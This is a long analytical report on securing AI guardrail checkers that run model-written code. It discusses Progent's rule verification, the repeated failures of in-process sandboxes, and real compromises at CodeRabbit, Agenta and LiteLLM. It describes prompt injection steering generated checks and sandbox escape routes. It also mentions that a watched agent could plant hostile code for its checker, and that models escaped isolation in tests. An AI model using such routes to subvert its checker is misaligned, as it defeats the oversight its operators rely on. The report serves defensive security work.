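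That assumption covers what the agent may do, but not what the generated Python could do to the checker. In the prototype, the enforcer runs this Python inside its own process and supplies the variables through a special dictionary, which the paper presents as a programming convenience, not a security barrier. An outsider has little opportunity to influence the code when the rules come only from the user's request. But when the rules come from a web page, a stranger's text can shape the code that a model writes and Sapien runs, as in GuardAgent. An operator could move the Python into a separate sandbox or turn this feature off.

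Another option is to let untrusted text change the rules but limit the direction of change. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system in which a model writes rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, then revises them as the agent learns more. They warn that revising rules from untrusted text can create "new attack surfaces". Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If `A(P)` is the set of tool calls that the current rules `P` allow, and `P'` is the proposed replacement, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

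```
A(P') ⊆ A(P)
```

The new rules must not allow anything the old ones forbade. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be satisfied, checks this. Any change that would widen the agent's permissions must be approved by a person or allowed by a setting the operator has chosen.

Suppose an agent is summarising a user's email, and one message asks it to send the whole inbox to a stranger. The message might fool the model into proposing a rule that allows this. The solver would detect the wider permission, and the approver could refuse it. A hostile message could still persuade the model to remove a permission the task needs, and Progent would apply that change automatically. This might stop the work but wouldn't give the attacker any new power over the agent.

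On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent, 2.5% with rules that the model wrote from the user's task alone, and 1.0% with the full system. In the main tests, the researchers had the approver accept every request, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore prevented nothing in those tests, and the low figure depends on the rules the model wrote. An appendix reports that Progent also remained robust against attacks adapted to it. This is the closest public test of whether hostile text can corrupt generated rules, and the results are encouraging, but Progent's rules are symbolic conditions, not programs.

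*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates still depend on the model correctly filtering out malicious instructions. This is right if the approver accepts everything. But the solver flags any update that would widen permissions, whatever led the model to propose it, so a careful approver can reject it. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. GuardAgent could not simply adopt this safeguard, because no solver can always compare what two arbitrary Python programs allow. Progent's solver can compare its rules because they use a small set of operations.

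### Reviewing the code

A person or another program can also inspect the check before relying on it. Conseca's rules come with explanations in plain English, and developers can ask users to approve them before the agent begins. This is practical for one set of rules per task but would be hard for GuardAgent, which writes a program for every action, so human review works best with checks that a model has written in advance. *VeriGuard*'s verification step automates part of this review, although the model writes both the conditions and the code.

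EVOLVE has a model review each function for ten kinds of security weakness. Yang and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20% of first drafts on average had such a weakness, even though the prompt had told the model to avoid them. In one case, a user wanted an agent to analyse their genetic data and send the results to their doctor. The function that EVOLVE wrote to guard against privacy risks could have put sensitive information into a log file. Yang and colleagues treat these weaknesses as ordinary mistakes, not as the result of an attack.

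When the reviewing model finds a problem, EVOLVE has it repair the function, for up to three rounds, and discards functions that still fail. Outside security researchers inspected samples of 120 functions from before and after this process. They found weaknesses in 32 functions before and 10 after on one benchmark, 29 and 9 on a second, and 25 and 7 on a third. The review helps, but 6% to 8% of the repaired functions still had a weakness.

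It is less clear how well the review would work against deliberate injection. The reviewing model's prompt includes the same user request and agent actions that the code-writing model read, although Yang and colleagues call the review independent. Text that misled one model could mislead the other, especially if both use the same underlying model. PandasAI's developers also added a model that checks whether code is safe, and NVIDIA thinks that check could be bypassed too. An operator could at least show the reviewer only the code and the policy.

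EVOLVE runs each new function in its sandbox, by default a Docker container, before the review, because the reviewer uses the results of that run. The review can therefore keep a harmful function out of the library, but only after the function has run once.

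## Why do sandboxes inside the host process keep failing?

An operator who installs GuardAgent has to decide how to contain the programs it writes. The easiest option is an in-process sandbox, which runs each program inside the checker's own process and removes the functions it could misuse. LiteLLM and Agenta have used this approach for code that users supply, and smolagents has used it for code that a model writes. Programmers have built such sandboxes since the 1990s, and several people who maintained them now advise against relying on them.

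### How the design works

Python once came with an in-process sandbox, a module called `rexec`. Python's *Restricted Execution* documentation describes a scheme in which trusted code acts as a supervisor and builds a "padded cell" for the untrusted code. For example, to let the untrusted code read files but not change them, the supervisor replaces Python's file-opening function, `open`, inside the cell with a function of the same name that raises an error whenever the code asks to write. The supervisor can also leave some functions out of the cell, such as those for making network connections. Many later designs add a filter that examines the code before it runs and rejects anything on a blocklist.

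A checker could treat a model-written check in the same way, which would have several advantages. The check starts as quickly as any other function, whereas a new process or virtual machine takes time to start. The operator has no extra service to install or pay for. The check can also work directly with the checker's data. If it ran in another process, the checker would normally have to convert the agent's log into bytes, and the other process would have to rebuild the log from them. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, wrote a sandbox called pysandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he describes how hard it became to share objects with the sandboxed code once he had started moving that code into a separate process.

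### Why hiding a function is not enough

When a supervisor leaves `open` out of the cell, the function stays in the memory that the checker and the untrusted code share, because the checker needs it for its own work. The supervisor has removed only the usual way to reach it, so the sandbox fails if the untrusted code can find another way.

Python and JavaScript offer many other ways because both languages have reflection, which lets a running program examine and use its own parts. Debuggers and testing tools depend on it. Through reflection, a program can get from an object to its type, or from a function to the variables of the module that defined it. Code that has received only a list of database names may therefore be able to follow links from that list to something the supervisor meant to hide. The maintainers of vm2, a JavaScript sandbox, call this the main difficulty in their README,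 which Socket reproduces. They write that there are so many ways to get from one object to another that an airtight in-process sandbox is extremely hard to build.

Builders usually respond with a deny-list, blocking each escape route as somebody discovers it, but an attacker needs only one route that the builders missed. Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, acknowledged that pysandbox relied mostly on a deny-list, "so any omission would lead to a vulnerability".

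An allow-list is safer, because if the builder forgets something, the code can't use it. But even a short list can expose a lot of code. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Stinner's warning to a developer who was trying to revive restricted Python that the set of names visible to the sandboxed code might look tiny, but the code behind it was huge. Allowing text strings, for example, meant exposing about 20,000 lines of C, the language the standard Python interpreter is written in. A mistake in those lines could let hostile code corrupt the interpreter's memory, and no restriction written in Python would stop it.

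Either kind of list can also go out of date, because a new version of the language may add syntax, types and links between objects that the person who wrote the list could not have considered.

### Python's two attempts

Python's developers built `rexec` for Grail, a web browser written in Python that could run applets, small programs downloaded from web pages. The Python 1.4 documentation explains that applets could not be trusted with the whole machine because they might come from anyone. `rexec` guarded against some of the problems with reflection, for example by blocking the link from a function to its surrounding variables.

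Python 2.2 then began to merge its built-in types with the classes that programmers define, and the restrictions did not cover everything that the resulting "new-style classes" made possible. In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, made the sandbox modules raise an error instead of running. He explained in his log message for *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7* (2003) that `rexec` "is not safe since the new-style classes".

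The decision affected the PostgreSQL database, whose PL/Python extension lets people write database functions in Python and relied on `rexec`. Its developers asked whether `rexec` would be replaced. Van Rossum (2003), in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, replied that it would not be for the time being, because the problem lay deep in the new class system, fixing it would require rethinking that whole system's security, and nobody had volunteered.

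Even before this, `rexec` set no limit on memory or processor time, according to Python's *rexec* documentation, so a badly written check that looped forever could have frozen the host program.

Stinner's attempt began in 2010. A developer called Tav had written a small Python sandbox and challenged the language's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner still thought the idea was promising, so he added more protections and released pysandbox that June. He used it to run a chat bot on a French Python channel, where visitors spent most of their time trying to break out of the sandbox.

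Somebody found the first hole after three months. It let hostile code tamper with the sandbox's own functions, and Stinner blocked several common operations to close it. Soon afterwards, he had to block another operation that had the same effect. Seven months later, more holes turned up. He also had to drop the time limit, because it couldn't interrupt long calculations inside the interpreter's C code.

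In autumn 2013 a security contest targeted pysandbox, and participants found two holes in less than a day. One let hostile code read files on the disk, although Stinner had blocked the functions for opening files. An unrelated built-in function would reveal a file's contents in its error messages. The other let hostile code use an ordinary error to reach the variables of the trusted program.

Stinner fixed both, but the first convinced him that the project was "broken by design". Blocking the functions that open files does little good if another function might open one while doing something else. To rule that out, a reviewer would have to examine the whole interpreter. Two of its main directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere could allow an escape.

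His other complaint was that pysandbox had become almost useless for legitimate programs. Sandboxed code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, a basic Python operation. Users couldn't switch off individual protections, because the sandbox's security depended on all of them. A check that only compares two lists might still have worked, but ordinary Python written by a model would have repeatedly hit the sandbox's limits.

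Several companies had contacted Stinner about using *pysandbox* in production. He now told people to put the entire Python process inside an external sandbox, such as one that uses seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which operations a process can request from the operating system. The warning on his *pysandbox* repository gives the same advice.

### Java's Security Manager

Stinner was adding restrictions to an interpreter designed without them. Java's developers had a much better starting point, because they could build permission checks into the language's own libraries. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a formal proposal to change Java, gives the history of their system, the Security Manager, which dates from the first version of Java and, like `rexec`, protected people from applets. Java then had only eight core packages, so it was feasible for library code to call the Security Manager before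 each sensitive operation, such as opening a file.

The libraries soon grew, and Java 1.2 brought a redesign that treated all code as untrusted by default and let users grant particular programs permission to use particular resources. An allow-list like this is the right approach in principle, but the checks had to be in the right place throughout the libraries, and they had to account for one part of Java using another. For example, a program without permission to read files may still request the local time, which requires Java to read its own time-zone file. The library must use its own, stronger permission for that step without giving that permission to the program.

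According to *JEP 486*, the follow-up proposal by Mullan and Buckley, over 1,000 methods had to check for permission by then, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. Java's library developers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind. Mullan also points out that some permissions allowed a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

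Few people used the Security Manager. It had no partial mode, so a developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. The checks were also slow. Many of those who did turn it on granted all permissions to their code, which removed the benefit.

Java 17 deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, and Java 24 permanently disabled it. A Java 24 program exits with an error if it is started with the Security Manager enabled. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a later release will remove the remaining interface.

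Java provides weaker evidence than Stinner does that in-process sandboxes cannot contain hostile code. The main reasons given in the two proposals are that the Security Manager took work to maintain, hardly anyone used it, and Java no longer supports applets. The proposals don't describe a long series of escapes. However, the Security Manager also could not stop speculative execution attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and a better permission system would not have solved that problem. For people who still need to run untrusted Java code, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own restrictions.

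### vm2 since 2023

These sandboxes may have failed because too few people maintained them. Stinner worked on pysandbox in his free time, and nobody volunteered to repair `rexec`. The recent history of vm2 is a partial test of this explanation, because the project closed and then returned with active maintenance.

vm2 runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js program (Node.js is the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser). The Hacker News (2026) lists seven sandbox escapes from 2022 and 2023. After the last of these, in July 2023, Patrik Simek, the maintainer, announced that he was discontinuing the project. In the discussion under vm2's *Discontinued* notice, a maintainer wrote that a security researcher had found vulnerabilities he was not able to fix. Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, treated the closure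 partly as a warning about open-source packages with too little support.

The project resumed in late 2025, and more escapes followed. In January 2026 the maintainers fixed CVE-2026-22709, which was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026). About a dozen more advisories came out together in May, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*. In August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) recorded another escape, also rated 9.8, and stated that an earlier fix had been insufficient. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists several more bypasses of earlier fixes.

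vm2's maintainers have been releasing fixes, and researchers have kept finding ways around them, so a lack of maintenance alone doesn't explain the problem. A larger team might still have done better, or the publicity may have attracted more people to look for holes.

New versions of Node.js have given sandbox maintainers more to fix. The escape in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), from May, affects only Node.js 25. One of the later flaws in GitLab's list affects vm2 on Node.js 26, even in its default configuration. An operator could therefore make a working sandbox unsafe by upgrading Node.js, even though upgrading is normally recommended for security.

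The vm2 maintainers acknowledge the "cat-and-mouse nature of in-process sandboxing" in their README and say that researchers will probably discover new bypasses. They ask users to install updates promptly and not to make vm2 their only defence. For users who need stronger isolation, they list alternatives, including separate processes and hardware-enforced isolation.

### What RestrictedPython promises

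RestrictedPython has lasted longer, and its developers claim less for it. Its releases go back to 2004, and the current version supports recent versions of Python. It is a tool for defining a smaller version of Python, which a developer can then use to build a restricted environment. Its documentation states that RestrictedPython is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

RestrictedPython replaces Python's normal compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the interpreter, with one that rejects programs using forbidden language features. According to its documentation, this step isn't sufficient by itself, because the compiled program can still call libraries. RestrictedPython includes some ready-made sets of safe functions, but the developer still has to choose which functions and libraries the program may use. The developer can also supply guards, small functions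 that control which attributes of an object the program may read or change. The documentation also says developers should protect the application and the server by other means.

Adding RestrictedPython to a checker is not enough to make it safe. If the operator's allow-list includes a library that can open files, the model-written check can open files too, even when RestrictedPython works as described.

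RestrictedPython has also had serious flaws. Safety, a vulnerability database, lists two from 2023 with severities of 9.9 and 7.7. In January 2025, a bug in the Python interpreter, rather than in RestrictedPython, let code bypass the restrictions through a relatively new language feature. GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) explains that the RestrictedPython developers removed support for the feature because they thought the bug should be fixed in Python itself.

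OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026), published in July 2026 with a severity of 8.3, describes a flaw in RestrictedPython itself. The compiler prevented untrusted code from replacing the guards in most places, but the developers had missed one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830*, how much an attacker could gain depended on the surrounding application. In the worst case, if the application also handled the sandboxed code's objects unsafely, the attacker could run any code on the machine.

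### Seven PraisonAI advisories in fifteen weeks

PraisonAI is a framework for building teams of AI agents. It isn't a safety checker, but its `execute_code` tool runs Python, which the developers tried to contain with language-level restrictions. The advisories from spring and summer 2026 show what happened as they repeatedly repaired those restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Identifier | Severity | What was wrong |
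| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April | CVE-2026-34938 | 10.0 | Hostile code could bypass all three layers of the sandbox |
| 8 April | CVE-2026-39888 | 9.9 | The default mode had a much shorter deny-list than the other mode |
| 10 April | CVE-2026-40158 | 8.6 | The filter did not recognise every way of referring to a forbidden item |
| 29 May | CVE-2026-47392 | 9.9 | A new bypass worked despite the three April patches |
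| 18 June | GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9 | 6.5 | Code could still read items on the deny-list |
| 11 July | CVE-2026-61447 | 10.0 | Another component ran model-written code with no sandbox |
| 15 July | CVE-2026-61438 | 7.0 | A third component had an inadequate filter |

The severities are CVSS scores, a standard rating from 0 to 10. The 15 July score uses a newer version of the standard, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

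The first five advisories concern the same tool, PraisonAI. Its developers released a fix for the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026), which CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34938* rates at the maximum severity. The next advisory came five days after the fix, and OSV's *GHSA-qf73-2hrx-xprp* (2026) rates it at 9.9. PraisonAI had two copies of its deny-list for different ways of running code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026) describes one copy that blocked more than 30 names and another, used by default, that blocked only 11. The developers had already blocked the four names that mattered for the escape in the longer copy, but all four were missing from the default one.

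The third flaw was in the filter. NVD's *CVE-2026-40158* explains that the filter looked for forbidden names in only one kind of expression, but Python has other ways to reach the same thing. OSV's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6.

The May advisory is the clearest evidence that the repairs were not enough. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026), the new bypass still worked after the patches for all three April vulnerabilities and let an attacker run commands on the host machine. The entry classifies the weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, the same weakness Stinner had acknowledged in his own design fourteen years earlier.

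OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026), another record of the same flaw, concludes that "Each patch introduces a new bypass opportunity." This is slightly too strong, because the advisories show patches that left other routes open, but nothing in them shows that a patch created one. The record then sensibly recommends isolation by the operating system, or replacing in-process execution with containers.

PraisonAI's developers fixed the May flaw and kept the sandbox. In June, GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) reported that code could get around the deny-list again. PraisonAI advertised three layers of defence, but only two were active by default, and the bypass defeated both. The June flaw has a lower severity rating because it was rated only for reading hidden information, not for changing anything or running commands.

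The July advisories concern other parts of PraisonAI. OSV's *CVE-2026-61438* (2026) describes an inadequate filter on scripts inside workflow files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61447* (2026) describes a component that ran code from a language model without any filter, import restrictions or sandbox, and an attacker could use prompt injection to influence that code. This second flaw isn't evidence against deny-lists, because the component didn't have one. It shows that developers who had spent three months repairing one sandbox could still have model-written code running unprotected elsewhere in the same product.

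PraisonAI is an imperfect example of a sandbox inside the host process, because by default `execute_code` started a separate process. But a new process normally keeps the ambient authority of the account that starts it. PraisonAI's restrictions were still Python restrictions, and code that got past them could run commands on the host. Moving code into another process helps with crashes and makes time and memory limits easier to enforce, which is mainly why Stinner wanted to do it. A separate process contains hostile code only if the operating system also gives it fewer rights.

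### What the restrictions are still good for

Many people who write code for someone else's system aren't attacking it. Plone, a system for managing websites, uses RestrictedPython for the small scripts that site administrators write. Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for Plone developers, presents the restrictions mostly as protection against mistakes. A script that waits for a reply from the network can hold up one of the few threads that serve visitors, and a few such scripts can make the site temporarily unavailable. A script that reads files carelessly might reveal users' password data. Plone therefore lets scripts import a few safe modules, such as those for mathematics and random numbers, and blocks the rest.

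The same reasoning applies to a model-written check. If a model imports a networking library for no good reason, a simple allow-list will stop the program with a clear error, which is useful even if a determined attacker could get around the list. The restrictions work best when the job is narrow. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests a language-level sandbox as an accessory when the developer can strictly define what the untrusted code needs to do. Comparing a nurse's permitted databases with the ones a query needs is such a job. But language restrictions often allow endless loops and excessive memory use, so an operator needs other limits for those.

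In-process sandboxes can also serve as the first of several layers. *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) quotes a participant in a 2010 exchange about pysandbox who guessed that Google worked this way when it ran other people's Python. In that setup, programmers would mainly use the language sandbox to learn what they could and couldn't do, while the operating system provided the real security. This is a good division of work because a hole in the Python restrictions would be inconvenient but wouldn't let an attacker take over the system. Somebody still has to maintain the inner layer, though, and Stinner found that strict rules can break legitimate code.

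The number of advisories also can't be read as a failure rate, because advisories don't record how many installations run hostile code or how often that code escapes. A popular sandbox may have more known flaws than an obscure one because more researchers have examined it. Severity scores don't measure how often attackers succeed, either. WASOC's *Node.js Module vm2 vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre, rated the January vm2 flaw as critical, but the centre had received no reports of anyone exploiting it on the state government's networks.

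An operator can learn more from the pattern of repairs than from their number. Researchers found holes in vm2 and PraisonAI soon after earlier fixes, sometimes in the fixes themselves, so operators could not assume that an up-to-date copy of either was safe against a capable attacker. If the host process also holds a company's model keys and its customers' conversations, the operator has to install each patch before someone exploits the hole, and has no protection against holes that nobody has reported.

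## Have real checkers been compromised by code they ran?

In January 2025 a security researcher got his own code to run on the live servers of CodeRabbit, a company whose AI reviews other people's programs. Researchers have also found flaws that would have let attackers run their own code in a Microsoft malware scanner, Agenta and LiteLLM. None of the public accounts of these four cases describes a criminal getting in this way.

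In each case, a person wrote the hostile code. Nobody tricked an overseeing model into writing it, and no watched agent attacked its checker. Models did get past their isolation in July 2026, but they were taking cybersecurity tests. At Microsoft and CodeRabbit, the hostile code was in the material under review, where a misbehaving watched agent could also put it. At Agenta and LiteLLM, the attacker submitted the code as a check.

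### Microsoft's malware scanner

Malware scanners ran suspicious code to judge it long before language models had guardrails. Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, the scanning component of Windows Defender and several of the company's business products, included a JavaScript interpreter called NScript, which evaluated any file or network traffic that looked like JavaScript. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), NScript had no sandbox and ran with the rights of LocalSystem, a Windows account that can install programs, change any data and create new users.

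On 6 May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, discovered that a specially made file could corrupt the engine's memory and let an attacker take control of the computer. NVD (2017) describes the flaw as type confusion, in which a program handles one kind of data as if it were another. The flaw was in the NScript interpreter itself, so limiting which functions a script could call would not have removed it.

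The victim didn't have to open anything. An attacker could email the file, and the scanner would normally examine it on arrival. An attacker could also upload the file to a website that accepted uploads and attack the site through the scanner on its server. Turning off real-time scanning only delayed the attack until the next scheduled scan.

Microsoft released a fix two days after the discovery, and most computers were due to receive it automatically within 48 hours. The fix corrected the bug but left untrusted scripts running with full system rights, so another bug in the interpreter could have had the same result.

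Microsoft introduced a sandbox for the antivirus program in October 2018. It acknowledged that researchers had found flaws in the code that reads untrusted files, but said it had seen no attackers targeting the program. Its engineers split the scanner into two processes. One keeps full rights for the tasks that need them, and the other, which has very few rights, does the riskiest work, such as reading untrusted files and unpacking archives.

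The sandboxed process can request parts of a file from the privileged process as it needs them, and it can read the shared malware data. It can't change that data or start new scans. Only the privileged process can repair an infected file, because hostile code that had taken over the sandbox might otherwise use a "repair" to alter a program. The engineers kept communication between the two processes to a minimum, since every exchange slows the scanner down.

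In its current documentation, Microsoft still tells administrators to enable the sandbox through a system setting. If the sandbox is off, the scanner examines files inside the privileged process. This keeps the computer protected against ordinary malware while someone investigates a fault, but it brings back the arrangement that made the 2017 flaw so serious.

### CodeRabbit's code reviewer

CodeRabbit uses AI, helped by dozens of conventional analysis tools, to review and comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes how he took over one of CodeRabbit's servers while working for Kudelski Security.

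He did it through RuboCop, a static analyser that looks for problems in Ruby programs, normally by reading them without running them. But a project can also supply extensions, which are Ruby code that RuboCop loads and runs. CodeRabbit used the settings it found in the project under review, so the author of a pull request could decide what RuboCop loaded. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for its tools, but RuboCop was running outside it.

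Amiet's code could read the server's environment variables, which held keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database's address and password, and the private key of CodeRabbit's app for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Customers had given the app permission to read and change their code, so an attacker with the app's private key could have copied private programs or hidden malware in published ones.

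CodeRabbit's AI reviewed the same pull request and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but the code ran anyway. According to Amiet, this happened because the AI did not understand that the code was running on CodeRabbit's own production system. Even if it had understood, it would have needed a way to keep RuboCop from starting.

Amiet says the key gave him read and write access to a million repositories, the places where programmers store projects. He took that figure from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised a million repositories under review, and he notes that it probably includes projects on GitLab and other services, which the GitHub key could not open. The leaked secrets also included a GitLab token, but he did not test what it could reach. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each of which could cover several repositories.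 He tried the key on only a couple of them because he didn't want to disrupt the service. The access was certainly very wide, but a million is better read as an upper estimate.

He reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and had RuboCop running inside the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services, found that only RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that stop anyone from deploying a service without it.

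CodeRabbit and Amiet both published their accounts on 19 August 2025. CodeRabbit wrote "No customer data was accessed", but further down it stated more cautiously that the investigation had found no evidence of access. An investigation can support only the more cautious claim. Nothing in Amiet's account contradicts that claim, since he describes confirming that the key worked and then stopping.

Amiet doubts that CodeRabbit could ever prevent its tools from running hostile code, because it uses dozens of tools and an update to any of them might create a new vulnerability. He recommends assuming that hostile code will run and isolating each tool, with no environment variables, only the information it needs, and no internet access unless it requires it. He also says that other companies he contacted, which he doesn't name, never replied and that their products were still vulnerable in August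 2025.

CodeRabbit is the most relevant of the four cases for anyone who uses a checker to review an AI agent's code, because a coding agent that can open a pull request can include the same kinds of files that Amiet did. The agent would still have to either know about the weakness and choose to exploit it, or follow a stranger's instructions to do so.

### Agenta's code evaluator

Agenta lets users write Python that scores the output of an AI application. Its server ran this code inside its own process and relied on RestrictedPython to contain it. The developers allowed the code to use numpy, a popular numerical library that scoring code might well need.

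According to NIST, numpy also gave access to Python's tools for inspecting a running program, which in turn gave access to the functions that control the operating system. Anyone with a login could use this to run anything on the server. The vulnerability came from the list of permitted libraries, which RestrictedPython leaves to the developer, rather than from a malfunction in RestrictedPython itself.

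MITRE's *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. It affected organisations that hosted Agenta's server themselves, but not people who used only Agenta's Python library in their own programs. In the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that a demonstration of the attack existed but lists no real attacks.

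The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.48.1 by removing numpy from the list. NewReleases' *github Agenta-AI/agenta v0.48.1* reproduces the release notes, which list the removal alongside routine changes such as newer Gemini models and better web testing, without identifying it as a security fix. That version seems to have come out around July 2025, about seven months before the public vulnerability record of February 2026. An administrator who read the notes had no particular reason to upgrade quickly, but the omission also avoided drawing attackers' attention to the flaw.

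Agenta later dropped RestrictedPython in version 0.60. The public record describes the replacement only as a "different execution model", so it's not clear whether the new model isolates the code any better.

### LiteLLM's custom guardrail

LiteLLM's proxy lets administrators write guardrails in Python and test them before use. The test function ran the code inside the proxy's process, after checking its text against a list of forbidden terms. In February 2026 the security company X41 D-Sec found a way around the list.

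Code that escaped had all the proxy's rights. In LiteLLM's default Docker image, a ready-made package for installing the proxy, it ran as root, the account with full control inside the container. Obsidian Security found related flaws independently, and its report *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker with this access could obtain, including the proxy's master key, its database password, the keys for every model provider and the text of every conversation passing through.

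An attacker could also change the conversations, because the proxy sits between an agent and its model. Obsidian Security showed that a compromised proxy could insert tool calls into the replies sent to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A customer who installed LiteLLM partly to restrict an agent could therefore end up giving an attacker control of it. Compromising the proxy could do much more harm than compromising a grader that only sees finished answers.

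The timelines in X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) and Obsidian Security's report together show how long the repair took. The table also uses Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code*, which reports what happened to decoy servers Zenity set up to attract attackers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 February | X41 D-Sec finds the flaw in the test function |
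| 18 February | LiteLLM acknowledges the report and expects a fix by the end of the following week |
| 19 February | Obsidian Security reports the guardrail flaw and two others |
| 24 February | LiteLLM's developers merge a partial fix |
| 8 April | X41 D-Sec publishes its findings, believing that no patch is available |
| 10 April | CVE-2026-40217 becomes public |
| 15 April | The developers replace the deny-list with RestrictedPython in the source code, and Zenity's decoys record the first probes |
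| 22 April | LiteLLM releases version 1.83.10-stable with the new restrictions |
| 25 April | Version 1.83.14-stable closes the last known ways for ordinary users to gain administrator access |

LiteLLM's developers merged a patch within the promised time, but it left the deny-list open to attack. Their communication seems to have been worse than their engineering. X41 D-Sec asked for news on 20 March, had an email bounce four days later, and published when the agreed embargo ended. Obsidian Security waited six weeks for a reply to a public message asking whether its report had arrived.

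For two weeks after X41 D-Sec published the details, no stable release contained the full fix. The company advised users to block the test function, keep the management interface off untrusted networks, limit who knew the master key and stop running the proxy as root.

Zenity Labs recorded 569 requests to the test function on its decoys between 15 April and 24 May. Of these, 520 were identical probes that arrived on the first day. The requests contained 47 different guesses at the master key. They show that people were looking for vulnerable proxies within a week of the publication. They don't show how many real proxies anyone broke into, because every recorded request went to a decoy.

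Sources disagree about which version contains the fix, but it is probably 1.83.10, since Obsidian Security reports that this release contained RestrictedPython. GitLab also gives 1.83.10, and a record published in July by OSV (2026) links to that release. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory from 11 May, gives 1.83.11 in its text, but its list of affected versions stops at 1.83.9. Either way, Obsidian Security now recommends at least 1.83.14, which also closes the related flaws.

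### Was the administrator credential a real barrier?

According to GitLab and OSV, an attacker needed an administrator's credential in the default setup, but this requirement gave less protection than their descriptions suggest.

Before version 1.82.0, one of the flaws that Obsidian Security reported let an ordinary user reach administrator-only functions, including the ones that ran guardrail code. The February patch made those functions check the user's role separately. After that, an attacker had to become an administrator first, which another flaw allowed until the April releases. Obsidian Security rates the whole chain at 9.9 out of 10 and the guardrail escape alone at 8.8.

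A credential can also leak. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace a later attack on LiteLLM to a company master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May. The key led the attacker to three GitHub tokens, and in October the company's own release system published a version containing malware. Their summary of the attack does not mention guardrail code, but the master key also protects the guardrail test function.

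GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) describes a second guardrail flaw, which received its own identifier in July 2026. The functions for creating and updating live guardrails did not apply the test function's restrictions, so they could accept code that the test function rejected. If the operator had not set a master key, the proxy could treat any caller as an administrator, so an attacker might not need a credential.

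This is almost certainly the variant that Obsidian Security reported in February and tracked under the earlier identifier. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.82.0, months before the new record appeared. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives it a severity of only 2.1, and GitLab gives it 4.7 on an older version of the scale. Both scores are based on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges and can do only limited damage. That is hard to reconcile with GitLab's own description, which says an attacker could run any code in the proxy's container and expose its secrets. An operator who sorted vulnerabilities by score could easily have put this one near the bottom.

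A guardrail can also expose secrets without any hostile code, by returning more data than necessary. According to a March 2026 notice in LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"*, when a custom guardrail returned all the request data it had received, the proxy logged that response, and the logs could then contain users' access keys in readable form.

### When the checker itself turns hostile

LiteLLM had another security failure in March 2026, when somebody published malicious versions of its software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the company believes the attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that it ran on its code before each release. Attackers had compromised the scanner, so the hostile code was in the checker rather than in the program it was checking.

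The incident shows how much a scanner can reach, though not that the code it scans can take it over. Trend Micro points out that scanners need wide access to the systems they examine, including settings and environment variables, so a compromised scanner can collect credentials without extra permission. CodeRabbit's server exposed its secrets for a similar reason. A tool that only needed to read Ruby files was running in an environment that held the keys to the whole service.

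### How the repairs compare

CodeRabbit moved RuboCop into a sandbox in twelve hours because the sandbox already existed. Microsoft took almost eighteen months after the 2017 flaw to offer a sandbox, after dividing a large program that its engineers had built to run with full rights. The difference is a good argument for separating the risky part of a checker from the start. Langfuse did this with its code evaluators, and the credentials stolen from them gave no access to anything.

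However, Tobias explains that organisations hosting Langfuse themselves can use a less secure local mode, which runs evaluators inside the main process. He warns them not to use it in production or with code they don't trust. An organisation that ignored the warning would have even less protection than Agenta's users had.

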